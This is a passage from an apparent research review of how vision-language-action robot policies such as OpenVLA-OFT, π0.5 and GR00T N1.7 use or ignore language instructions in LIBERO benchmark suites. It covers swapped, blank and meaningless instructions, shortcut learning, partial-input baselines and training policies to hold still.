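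None of the wrong instructions in Long can be carried out, so the share there measures how far a policy carries on with the scene's own task when it cannot follow its instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed that task in 87% of episodes and π0.5 in 58%, while base OpenVLA never did. Base OpenVLA's share of 100% is evidence that it depends on the correct instruction, but not that it obeys a wrong one, because it could not have completed the other task. In the other suites, the probe does not show what the robot did when it failed, although Xie and Alanwar recorded which task the robot completed instead in a similar test.

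### Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with the original OpenVLA

The two versions of OpenVLA are built on the same 7-billion-parameter network and learned from the same demonstrations. But when given the wrong instruction on Object, one lost nearly all its success and the other lost almost none.

The difference may not come from training, because Kim and colleagues also gave OpenVLA-OFT wrist-camera images and readings of the robot's state. Base OpenVLA receives only a single third-person image and the instruction. Seeing the objects up close and knowing the arm's position could help OpenVLA-OFT recognize the scene's usual task or continue a movement it has already begun. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs confound the comparison. The two versions also output actions differently.

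*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of such policies on a real UR5 arm, gives some reason to suspect that the extra camera leads policies to rely on accidental visual regularities. It describes FiLM, which scales and shifts visual features according to the instruction, as essential to prevent this when a policy uses both third-person and wrist cameras. This is training advice, not an experimental result, but the OpenVLA-OFT policies in the probe used both cameras without FiLM.

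Fei and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. Reworded instructions lowered its success by 22.1 points, compared with 15.6 for the version with the camera and 49.7 for base OpenVLA. The camera may explain some of OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of rewording, but probably not most of it. Running the wrong-instruction probe on the version without the camera would show whether the same is true of the low share on Object.

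Using the wrong software library can also distort comparisons between base OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified copy of a standard library, in which the network processes each word using later words as well as earlier ones. When Li and colleagues ran base OpenVLA with that copy, it completed only 6 of 20 Spatial episodes (30%), with no error message. Both copies have the same version number, so other researchers could easily use the wrong one. The table's figures for base OpenVLA come from the unmodified library.

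### Two reasons for stability under rewording

A policy will keep its score on a reworded instruction if it understands the new wording or if it never uses the instruction. The language share helps tell these cases apart.

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object by 1.6 points, which is within the range of chance. Another task's instruction also lowered it by only 1.6 points, so the small drop is no evidence that the model understood the new wording. On Goal, rewording lowered success by 10.4 points. All of the model's success there depends on the instruction (a share of 100%), and it kept about nine-tenths of that success, so it must have identified the right task from most of the reworded instructions despite the larger drop.

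π0.5 on Object is a third case. Its share is 67%, yet rewording changed its success by only +1.0 points. Here the policy responds to the instruction and also copes with new wording.

Rewording the instruction lowered base OpenVLA's Spatial success from 85.6% to 47.6%. With the wrong instruction it scored only 2.4%, even though that sentence came from its training data and the rewordings were new to it. Unfamiliar text alone therefore does not explain the collapse in the probe, and the task described in the instruction also mattered.

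One of the researchers, who did not know each rewording's type or suite, judged that 78 of the 240 were faulty because they changed the task. Excluding these left every estimated drop in success within its original 95% interval. On the Goal suite, the faulty rewordings lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 17.3 points and the others lowered it by 8.6, as one would expect if the policy sometimes followed the changed meaning.

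The probe can also check whether a policy became robust to rewording by ceasing to use language. Li and colleagues trained base OpenVLA further on Spatial demonstrations with reworded instructions. Before this training, rewording the instructions lowered success by 38.0 points. Afterward, it raised success by 2.0 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If the policy had stopped using its instruction, it should also have started to succeed when given the wrong one, but it succeeded in only 2.8% of those episodes, compared with 2.4% before the extra training.

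### Partial-input baselines and what their failure means

Li and colleagues call their probe a partial-input baseline, language researchers' term for a model trained on only part of each example to find out whether a dataset contains shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used one for a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 67% of examples in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as the word "nobody" in contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports similar tests on ten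 datasets.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) extended the method to agents that move through simulated buildings, replacing either the images or the language with zeros. On one navigation benchmark, in buildings absent from the training data, a model with instructions but no images succeeded in 22.1% of episodes, compared with 19.6% for the full model. They recommended that researchers always report results without language as well as results without vision.

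For robot policies, the strict equivalent of these baselines is a policy trained only on vision. The wrong-instruction probe is closer to the replacement test of Elazar and colleagues, because it tests a policy trained on complete inputs. A model trained on partial inputs is a different model, so it can show only that a shortcut exists.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that models given the full input do not always take the shortcut. They chose examples that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly without the context, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. A model trained on full inputs got at least 75% of the rewritten examples right in seven of eight categories, and 42% in the other. On Object, the same shortcut is available to both versions of OpenVLA, but OpenVLA-OFT relies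 on it and base OpenVLA does not.

A dataset may contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each possible answer, and the premise is the answer written out as a word. A model given only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, so the dataset looks hard, but a model also given the premise can score 100% by copying it.

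They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A model given only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of examples. Adding the last noun of the premise, which would seem useless to a person, raised this to 74.6%. With that noun, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full premise.

The Goal suite resembles the artificial dataset. A vision-only policy does no better than chance there, but the suite has only ten fixed instructions, and a policy can use each one as a label for a movement. Li and colleagues cite the warning and accept that a failing baseline does not by itself prove that the full policy uses the missing input. Their probe gives stronger evidence because it changes only the text given to one trained policy, so that change must have caused the fall in success from nearly 100% to zero. The probe still cannot show whether the policy understood the sentence or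 only recognized it as one of ten labels.

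## Swapping and degrading the instruction in three suites

The wrong-instruction probe shows when a robot fails its original task, but not what it does instead. Xie and Alanwar ran a similar experiment in September 2026 that recorded which task the robot completed, if any. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. On Goal, both policies almost always carried out a swapped instruction. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT almost never did, and π0.5 did in 28% of episodes. Xie and Alanwar then tried to make OpenVLA-OFT ignore its instruction on Goal too, by marking every training image with a colored square that identified the task. The policy kept following the instruction, so the instruction being redundant cannot alone explain why policies ignore language elsewhere.

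### From a full sentence to a blank

The method comes from perception research, in which experimenters give people two conflicting sources of information and see which one their answers follow. Here the two sources are the scene and the instruction. The robot starts from a fixed arrangement of objects and receives the instruction for a different task that is possible in that scene. Each scene in the Goal suite allows nine such swaps, and each scene in the Object suite allows five. The Spatial suite allows none, so there the researchers only degraded the correct instruction.

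Each instruction had six versions: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, a nonsense version with its letters replaced by random ones, and a blank. On Goal, each version had 450 swapped episodes (ten scenes, nine swaps and five starting states). The table gives the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot completed the instructed task.

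| Version of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | π0.5, Goal | OpenVLA-OFT, Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 | 0–1 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 | 0–1 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 | 0–1 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 | 0–1 |
| Random letters or blank | 10–13 | 7–12 | 0–1 |

Li and colleagues could not tell whether the policies that scored zero on Goal with the wrong instruction had followed it or had only been disrupted by it. The 97% on Goal resolves this by showing that OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 nearly always follow the wrong instruction. GR00T N1.7 does too. Jang and colleagues gave two versions of it the instruction for another task in the same scene, and the two versions completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. With a blank instruction and the same starting states, they completed it in only 3% and 5%.

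Some of the loss from deleting words is unavoidable. The instructions for putting the wine bottle on the rack and on the cabinet differ mainly in the destination, and without that word a robot can only guess. When only the content words were kept, a person could usually still work out the task, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 23 points and π0.5 lost 15. Both policies therefore depend partly on the familiar form of the sentence. Paraphrases did almost no harm, but they were probably mild. The rewritten instructions in LIBERO-Plus reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 53.2% on Goal.

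When the instruction is unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT carries out a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. The 10–13% in the table is therefore coincidence, not residual instruction following. π0.5 also carries out a single default task.

Blurring both camera images and adding noise to them lowered completion of the instructed task on Goal by the same proportion for every version of the instruction. With the original sentence, completion fell from 97% to 11%. People rely more on touch when their vision is blurred, but the policy can't make up for degraded images on Goal by relying more on the sentence, because the sentence specifies the task and only the images show where the objects are. Object would suit this test better, because both the layout and the sentence identify a target there. If mild blur made the policy follow swapped instructions more often, that would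 show that it still had access to the sentence but normally gave it too little weight.

### The same weights obey on Goal and ignore on Object

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's own task in 97 to 100% of swapped episodes, whichever version of the instruction it received, even though every swap here named an object in view. This agrees with the very low language share that Li and colleagues found for this policy and suite. Success was also 97 to 100% when the instruction was random letters, as the nonsense demonstration in LIBERO-PRO had suggested.

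These results come from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained only on Object. Xie and Alanwar also tested a version trained on all four suites, which carried out the swapped instruction in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object. This version had learned to tell instructions apart and act on them, but in Object scenes the instruction had no effect on which object it fetched. Whether OpenVLA-OFT follows an instruction therefore depends on the scene.

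The next table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the task when the researchers had replaced its instruction with random letters or deleted it.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one suite each | 61–64 | 97–100 | 10–13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 82–86 | 100 | 10 |
| π0.5 | 76–79 | 62–72 | 7–12 |

All three policies do worst on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar add that OpenVLA-OFT showed the same pattern in the blank-instruction test in LIBERO-Plus, keeping most of its success on Object and losing most of it on Goal. This supports the suspicion that "Long" in the text of LIBERO-Plus is a mistake.

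The Spatial result is harder to explain. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on that suite alone either kept nearly all its success on a task or lost nearly all of it, so an average of 61 to 64% means that roughly four of the ten tasks failed. But Lian and colleagues had shown with a vision-only policy that the scenes contain enough information for most of the suite. Either OpenVLA-OFT had come to rely on the instruction for some tasks it could have recognized by sight, or the strange text disrupted it. Li and colleagues measured a higher success rate, 74.4%, with a familiar but wrong sentence, which suggests that the strange text caused some disruption.

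The version trained on all four suites scored about 20 points higher on Spatial with unreadable instructions, at 82 to 86%. That is close to the 83.2% that *When Vision Overrides Language* reports for a version trained the same way and tested without an instruction. Studies may therefore appear to disagree about Spatial only because they tested different versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

### Why π0.5 gives three different outcomes on Object

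π0.5 divided its swapped Object episodes three ways. It completed the instructed task in 28%, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. With unreadable instructions, it completed the scene's own task in 62 to 72% of episodes. A valid instruction for another task therefore drew the robot away from the usual target much more often than a meaningless one did, so π0.5 was clearly responding to the instruction.

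Xie and Alanwar describe this as a redundant cue that training has kept "at a weight that fails when the cues conflict". On this view, two-fifths of the episodes fail because the instruction and the layout conflict and neither has enough weight to reliably determine what the policy does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, provide evidence for a simpler explanation, that π0.5 treats names as locations, as it did in *ManipScope*. They recorded where the robot first closed its gripper in five Object scenes, each with an instruction naming another object. They chose the pairs so that the scene's usual target, the named object, and the named object's position in its own training scene were in three different places. π0.5 first closed its gripper at the named object's training position in 157 of 200 episodes, at the scene's usual target in 36, and at the named object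 itself in only two. OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual target in all 100 of its episodes.

Object targets stand in only two places during training. If π0.5 goes to the named object's old place and delivers whatever it finds there, a swapped instruction can have three results:

- The named object's old place is also where the scene's usual target stands. The robot delivers the usual target, and the simulator records the scene's own task.
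- The old place is the other one, and the named object happens to be standing there now. The simulator records the instructed task.
- The old place is the other one, and a third object is standing there. The robot delivers that object, or tries to, and the result counts as neither.

On this account, the instruction sent the robot to that place, so the 30% does not show the scene overriding the instruction. Some of the 42% may be clean deliveries of a third object rather than failures caused by conflicting cues. Xie and Alanwar found the same three-way split in every scene, so the outcome must vary with the named object or from run to run, not with the scene. The 28% for the instructed task is very close to the 30% of *ManipScope* runs in which π0.5 moved the named object first. Sorting the swapped episodes by each named object's old place would show whether this account is right.

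The 30% for the scene's own task is close to the 32.0% in Li and colleagues' probe and far below Jiang and colleagues' 69.5%. Xie and Alanwar used a version of π0.5 from the open-source robotics project LeRobot, and Zhang and colleagues used Physical Intelligence's own release, so the strong effect of the name is not limited to one set of weights.

### A colored square that identified the task

The contrast between Goal and Object suggests that policies ignore their instructions when the scene already identifies the task. But there are only three suites, and they differ in their objects and movements as well as in how much information the instruction adds. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to produce the effect on Goal by making the instruction redundant.

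They trained base OpenVLA on the 428 Goal demonstrations with the OpenVLA-OFT method in two separate runs. In one run, every image from the third-person camera had a colored square near its top left corner, with a different color for each of the ten tasks. The square was 32 by 32 pixels in a 256 by 256 pixel image. Random cropping during training sometimes trimmed the square but always left its color visible. The other run used the same demonstrations without the square.

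In the first run, the image identified the task in every frame, as the layout does on Object. The uncertainty H(T | o) fell from about 3.3 bits to zero, so a policy could have ignored the instruction without performing worse. If redundancy decides which cue a policy uses, the policy trained with the square should have followed the square at least some of the time when the square and the instruction conflicted.

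The policy trained with squares still followed the instruction when the square indicated a different task. It carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. It also had not learned to use the square as a fallback. When the instruction was unreadable and the square was the only remaining sign of the task, the policy completed the indicated task in 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the policy trained without squares. Removing the square, or changing it to the color of the instructed task, changed no result by more than five percentage points.

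Redundancy alone therefore doesn't make a policy ignore its instruction, although a policy can ignore its instruction without losing success only if the instruction is redundant. Base OpenVLA and π0.5 had already suggested this, since both respond to the instruction on Object, where they don't need it. The square adds a controlled comparison between two training runs that differ only in whether the image identifies the task. The result is also consistent with the mathematics behind LangForce, under which a policy can ignore a redundant instruction but doesn't have to.

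### The pathway with a head start

Xie and Alanwar had expected the square to work, and they attribute its failure to competition between input pathways. Training changes a network in response to its remaining errors. Base OpenVLA had already learned from many robot episodes with instructions, so it could already map instructions to movements. Once that mapping predicted the Goal demonstrations well, too little error remained for the network to learn much about what the square's colors meant. On Object, they argue, the layout had the advantage because the image encoder already represented it.

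Xie and Alanwar draw on an analysis by Huang and colleagues, who proved that inputs compete in networks that process each input separately and combine the results at the end. The network learns the pathway that reduces the error first and may never learn another. Vision can also lose this competition, and models that answer questions about pictures often neglect the picture when the text alone predicts the answer. Xie and Alanwar compare the first pathway's head start to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the green ink of the word "red", while children who cannot yet read are not slowed.

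OpenVLA-OFT's Object version complicates this explanation because it was also built on base OpenVLA. Its connection from sentences to movements had the same head start, but the policy still came to rely on the layout. The explanation therefore holds only if the layout had a larger advantage over the sentence than the square did. This is plausible, because a robot has to locate its target in the image anyway to grasp it, and on Object it only has to choose between two places. The square is unrelated to the movement, covers less than 2% of one camera's image, and would have to indicate which of ten tasks to do.

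Xie and Alanwar also report no control run trained on the tagged images without instructions, so it is unclear whether the network could learn to use the square at all. If such a policy succeeded on most Goal tasks, that would show that the network could use the square but relied on the instruction when it had both. If success stayed near 10%, the square would have been too hard to learn in 15,005 training steps, and the experiment would not be evidence about competition between the two cues.

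### Visual cues that did win

Policies have also learned in training to follow other visual cues instead of the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes such shortcuts to datasets whose separate parts each contain little variety and differ greatly from one another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* borrows that paper's test, which films two Spatial tasks, each from its own camera angle. After training, the researchers swapped the angles, so that the view matched one task and the instruction matched the other. They did the same with background colors in RoboTwin, another simulator, where a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. In training, the background was brown for every left placement and white for every right placement.

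The table shows how often, in per cent, each policy attempted the task that the visual cue indicated when the cue contradicted the instruction. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Camera angle, LIBERO | Background, RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action network | 17 | 100 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45 | 100 |

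π0 and π0.5 had learned from robot data with instructions before this training, as base OpenVLA had, and they still followed the visual cue almost without exception. Earlier practice with language therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction wins. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never followed the cue, so the data don't decide the outcome alone either. It was hardly a model of obedience, though, since it completed only 10% of the LIBERO episodes and 5% of the RoboTwin episodes in which cue and instruction disagreed.

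The two SmolVLA rows with the same vision-language model are the best evidence for the head start. They differ only in whether the action network was first trained on other robot data or started from random weights. On RoboTwin, the policy never followed the background with that earlier training and always followed it without. The effect was weaker with camera angles, where the 17% is an average of very uneven runs. *When Listening Becomes Easier* also reports that, in both SmolVLA and π0, earlier training of the action network gave the instruction more influence from the start over the network's internal representation of the action.

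The kind of visual cue matters too. On a real two-armed robot, the same researchers paired a green cup with the target on the right and a purple cup with the target on the left. When they reversed the pairing, SmolVLA never attempted the task that the color indicated, and the version with the older vision-language model did so in 17.5% of trials. After they retrained both policies with a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, the rates rose to 27.5% and 100%. Each condition had only one training run, but the results suggest that a cue that changes much of the image is easier to learn than a small, local one. The colored square was small and local, so it may have had less influence than the instruction because it was a weak cue, and not only because the instruction had an initial advantage.

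The head-start explanation fits either result, because whichever cue the policy follows can be said afterwards to have had the head start. A stricter test would deliberately give the square the head start by training a policy on the tagged Goal images with blank instructions until it succeeds, and only then restoring the sentences. If the head start determines which cue the policy follows, that policy should keep following the square when the instruction names a different task.

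## Empty and meaningless instructions in a scene with ten possible tasks

On the Goal suite, Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fall back on a default task when the instruction is blank. In October 2026, Jang and colleagues gave six policies blank instructions on the same suite and also measured whether the robot stayed still, as most people would expect. None of the policies ever kept it still, and five of them often completed one of the suite's ten tasks.

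### What a low success rate can hide

Jang and colleagues took 20 starting states from each of the ten Goal tasks, 200 in all, and ran every instruction from the same states with the same random seeds. Any difference between two instructions therefore comes from the text. The simulator evaluated all ten success checks after every step, for up to 300 steps, and each episode fell into one of four categories:

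- Completion: the robot does any of the ten tasks, whether or not the instruction named it.
- Attempt: the robot completes nothing, but the gripper touches an object or a fixture such as the stove.
- Non-contact motion: the robot completes and touches nothing, but the gripper moves 5 cm or more.
- Non-start: the robot completes and touches nothing, and the gripper stays within 5 cm of where it began.

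LIBERO ordinarily scores only the scene's own task, so a robot that completes a different task gets zero, the same as one that never moves.

The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is one tenth of the completion rate. Evo-1 is a small policy built on a vision-language model with a billion parameters. Of the two versions of GR00T N1.7, one is NVIDIA's version for Goal, and Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the other from NVIDIA's version for Long.

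| Policy | Own task, right instruction | Any task, blank | Own task, blank | A tenth of "any task" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 63.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | 96.0 | 43.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

No policy had any non-starts with a blank instruction. The ordinary score can be misleading, most clearly for π0.5, which scored only 9.0% but finished some task in 188 of 200 episodes.

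The last column explains why the ordinary score is so low. Let q_k be the share of episodes in which the robot completes task k. Each task supplied a tenth of the starting states, and Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between the ten tasks in where the objects start. If the images give no clue to the scene's own task, the robot's choice matches it one time in ten, and the expected success rate is

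q_1/10 + q_2/10 + … + q_10/10 = (completion rate)/10.

This holds no matter how strongly the policy favors one task. All six measured rates are within 1.4 points of the prediction, so the policy's success on the scene's own task was a coincidence here.

SmolVLA is the exception among the six. It completed a task in only five of the 200 episodes, but it touched the stove first in 198. With "do something" it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but the arm moved in all of them, typically by about 42 cm. Counting only completions or only contacts would have made many of these episodes look like a robot holding still. SmolVLA is also the weakest of the six when given the right instruction, so it may have no default task or may have one that it usually fails to finish. In all five completions it turned on the stove, which fits the second explanation.

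### Different defaults in identical scenes

The next table shows the task that each policy completed most often with a blank instruction. For each of three uninformative instructions, it also gives the number of episodes, out of 200, in which the policy completed that task.

| Policy | Favorite task | Blank | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Bowl on the plate | 119 | 99 | 70 |
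| Evo-1 | Bowl on the plate | 70 | 41 | 78 |
| Fast-WAM | Bowl on the plate | 53 | 72 | 57 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's | Bowl on the cabinet | 45 | 43 | 46 |

With a blank instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 mostly put the wine bottle on the rack (52 episodes) or turned on the stove (45).

Because all the policies started from the same 200 scenes, Jang and colleagues conclude that the favorite task depends on the policy and its training rather than on the scene. They add that four of the policies differ in their favorites even though, as far as is documented, they trained on the same four suites. However, three of those four share a favorite, and the fourth is SmolVLA, whose developers do not specify its training data. The shared favorite may come from the Spatial suite, where every task ends with the black bowl on the plate. Counting the matching task in Goal, 11 of the 40 training tasks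 end this way. Frequency explains the favorites of the two GR00T versions less easily, because the ten Goal tasks are about equally common in the demonstrations.

Zhan and colleagues also attribute such behavior to frequency, suggesting that ordinary policies respond to a vague instruction by doing whatever was common in training. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild* (2025) offers a little evidence for this from informal trials of a version of π0-FAST on a real robot at the University of Pennsylvania. Given a long string of random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the data used to fine-tune that version. Given "xxx", it reached repeatedly for blocks. The report gives no counts for either test, but the different responses suggest that a policy may have more than one default.

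In the simulated tests by Jang and colleagues, the choice of meaningless text mattered less. They report that each policy completed the same task most often with all three inputs. Their counts show a marginal exception for Evo-1, which put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times when given "do something". π0.5 also put the bowl on the plate much less often with "xxx" than with a blank, although it completed almost as many tasks overall. Text with no information about the task can therefore still change how often a policy does each task.

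Jang and colleagues measured more directly how similarly the fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 treated different instructions by comparing the first action chunks it produced. The policy responded to "do something" almost as it did to a blank instruction. With the random seed fixed, the chunks for the two typically differed by 0.23 on a standardized scale, while changing only the seed made a difference of 0.59 and a real instruction made a difference of 2.67.

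The software around a policy can also fill in a blank instruction before it reaches the network. LeRobot's code for GR00T N1.7, for example, replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task." Two studies that both report using a blank instruction may therefore have given the network different text.

### The same start with another random seed

Like π0, GR00T N1.7 turns random noise into movements, so changing the seed can change what the robot does. Jang and colleagues ran the two GR00T versions with three more seeds. With a blank instruction, two seeds led to the same outcome from the same starting state in only 47 to 65% of cases. The overall completion rates were steadier, varying by 10.5 points for the fine-tuned version.

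The starting positions still have some effect on which task the policy does. If they had none, two seeds would produce the same outcome only as often as two random draws from the policy's overall mix of outcomes. Based on the counts above, that would be about a quarter of the time for the fine-tuned version and 38% for NVIDIA's. The observed rates are higher, so small differences in the scene make some tasks more likely but don't determine which one the policy does.

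A default task is therefore better understood as a set of probabilities over the ten tasks than as a fixed response. Even π0.5, which had the strongest preference, put the bowl on the plate in only 119 of its 188 completed episodes. So a single blank-instruction episode, or a short series of pictures from one, is weak evidence of what a policy usually does.

### Generic commands on all four suites

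Zhan and colleagues tested π0 and π0.5 with blank and generic instructions in January 2026. They used all four suites but only the ordinary score. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0, blank | 29.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |
| π0, "do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
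| π0.5, original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| π0.5, blank | 65.0 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 72.0 |
| π0.5, "do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |

On Goal, these scores don't show whether a robot did nothing or did the wrong task. A rough estimate comes from assuming that one in ten completed tasks happens to be the scored one. With "do something", π0's 2.2% would then mean that it completed some task in about a fifth of episodes, and π0.5's 10.8% that it completed one nearly every time. The π0.5 estimate agrees with the 90.0% that Jang and colleagues measured with the same words. π0 probably finished no task in most episodes, but its estimate is uncertain because it is based on very few successes.

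The results on Object need a different explanation, because there the scene identifies the task. π0.5 succeeded in 52 to 56% of episodes and π0 in 41 to 43%, not far from half. Zhang and colleagues found that π0, like π0.5, tends to go to where the named object stood in training. Without a name, both policies might usually go to the same one of the two places where Object targets stood in training. This would succeed about half the time if the ten targets were evenly divided between the two places. Success rates for the separate tasks would test this explanation. If it is right, most of them should be close to either 0 or 100%.

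Unfamiliar text can also hurt performance by itself. In another test, Zhan and colleagues gave each word of the instruction an 80% chance of being replaced with a mask marker. Some of the original words survived, so these instructions contained more information than a blank. π0 still did worse with them, averaging 7.8% over the four suites compared with 25.2% for a blank. The markers most likely disrupted it, though a few leftover words could also have pointed to the wrong task. π0.5 did slightly better with the masked instructions than with a blank (55.5% against 50.1%).

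Shuffling the words of the original instruction had little effect. On Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, π0 still succeeded in 91.6% of episodes and π0.5 in 94.8%. These policies can therefore succeed with an instruction that looks like nonsense to a person, as long as it contains the familiar words.

With the command "do something" on Object, both policies using Zhan and colleagues' remedy, which amplifies the effect of the instruction, succeeded in over 96% of episodes. Those robots therefore acted almost every time, contrary to the researchers' warning that the remedy may make a robot hesitate or do nothing when the command is vague.

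### Requests for another task and for the impossible

Valid instructions have a much stronger effect on Goal, where they clearly determine which task the policy performs. With a swapped instruction, the two GR00T versions completed the requested task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, and the scene's own task in 0.5% and 0.0%. In 179 of the 200 starting states, the fine-tuned version completed the requested task when given its instruction but not when given a blank one. The reverse happened in one state.

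Jang and colleagues also wrote six instructions that name objects in the scene but ask for something the robot cannot do, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version held still in any of its 200 episodes. The fine-tuned version completed one of the scene's ten possible tasks in 61.0% of episodes, and NVIDIA's version did so in 73.0%.

For the fine-tuned version, this is about the same as with a blank instruction (63.0%). NVIDIA's version completed far more tasks than with a blank instruction (43.5%), so it cannot have treated the impossible requests as blank. It may have matched words such as "bowl" and "cabinet" to a similar instruction from its training. Jang and colleagues do not establish how the two versions chose among the tasks.

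They conclude that language selects the task but does not control whether the robot starts. The evidence that language selects the task is strong on Goal, but they tested swapped and impossible requests on only two versions of one policy design. The claim about starting has broader support, since all six policies moved in every episode when the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx".

A robot that fails after an impossible instruction has not necessarily refused it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on 1,413 contradictory, false or infeasible instructions written for LIBERO scenes. It paired each run with one that had the same starting state but a valid instruction, then examined the pairs in which the robot completed the original task with the valid instruction and failed it with the faulty one. In the failed runs, the gripper still covered on average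 59 to 74% of its usual approach to the original target, depending on the policy, and the robot's movements were only 13 to 37% smaller. If the policies had refused, the robot should have stayed away from the target and moved much less.

The approach figure does not prove that the robot was still reaching for the original target, because reaching for a neighboring object would also bring the gripper closer to that target. But the movements were too large for the robots to have generally stopped. Hou and colleagues also added a request to check whether the instruction made sense and to stop if it did not. This request had no consistent effect when the instruction was faulty, and it lowered success with valid instructions by 20.2 points for OpenVLA and 38.8 points for π0-FAST.

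### Training a policy to hold still

Demonstrations normally don't show a robot correctly doing nothing, and some developers delete the steps in which the arm is stationary. Jang and colleagues therefore added hold-still examples when they fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 Goal demonstrations. In 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and replaced the recorded action with holding still. They repeated this training with three random seeds. The control is the fine-tuned version from the earlier tests, which had the same demonstrations and settings but no replacements. The table gives the results in per cent.

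| Instruction and measure | Without hold-still examples | With hold-still examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right instruction, own task completed | 92.5 | 91.5–95.0 |
| Blank, "do something" or "xxx", any task completed | 60.5–63.0 | 0.0 |
| Absent object, any task completed | 63.5 | 66–70 |

The training completely stopped the policies from carrying out tasks when the text was meaningless, and their performance on real instructions did not measurably drop. The policies also avoided completing tasks when given neutral sentences that were new to them, such as "the sky is blue" and "the coffee is hot", so the effect was not limited to memorized strings.

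But the training did not help with requests such as "open the refrigerator door" in a scene without a refrigerator. None of the three policies held still in any of those episodes, and they completed tasks about as often as the control. Each sentence also led to the same pattern of outcomes in all three policies and the control, which suggests that its wording affected which task the robot chose.

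The policies had learned to distinguish text that resembles a task instruction from text that does not. Training required nothing more, because every instruction in the normal form came with a demonstration and every hold-still example came with text that looked different. A policy could therefore get both right without comparing the instruction with the objects on the table.

Even with meaningless text, the policies avoided tasks more reliably than they stayed in place. The gripper touched nothing in 98 to 100% of these episodes, but small movements added up over 300 steps. Depending on the text, one of the three policies stayed within 5 cm of its starting position in 87.5 to 100% of episodes. The other two did so in 1 to 57% and 25 to 81%. Three training runs are too few to establish how often the method works.

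Jang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the robot from starting. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six policies, and it cut SmolVLA's success with real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The second method was a separate program that kept the arm still whenever the first action chunk was close to the one for a blank instruction. It worked for five policies, but with π0.5 it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of real instructions. A simpler rule that blocks all movement until some text arrives would handle only blank instructions.

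The missing training examples would be instructions that look normal but do not fit the scene. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made such examples in *Leap-VLA* by pairing scenes with instructions from other LIBERO suites. They used them to train an added component that checks whether an instruction fits the scene and stops the robot if it does not. They report that it stopped the robot on mismatched instructions without lowering success on feasible ones.

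The arrangement of the training examples determines whether a component like this has to examine the scene. If an instruction about a basket appears in training only as a mismatch, the component just has to recognize the sentence. It would have to examine the scene only if the same sentence also appeared in training with a basket on the table and a demonstration of the robot using it.

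## Where the instruction acts inside the network and during an episode

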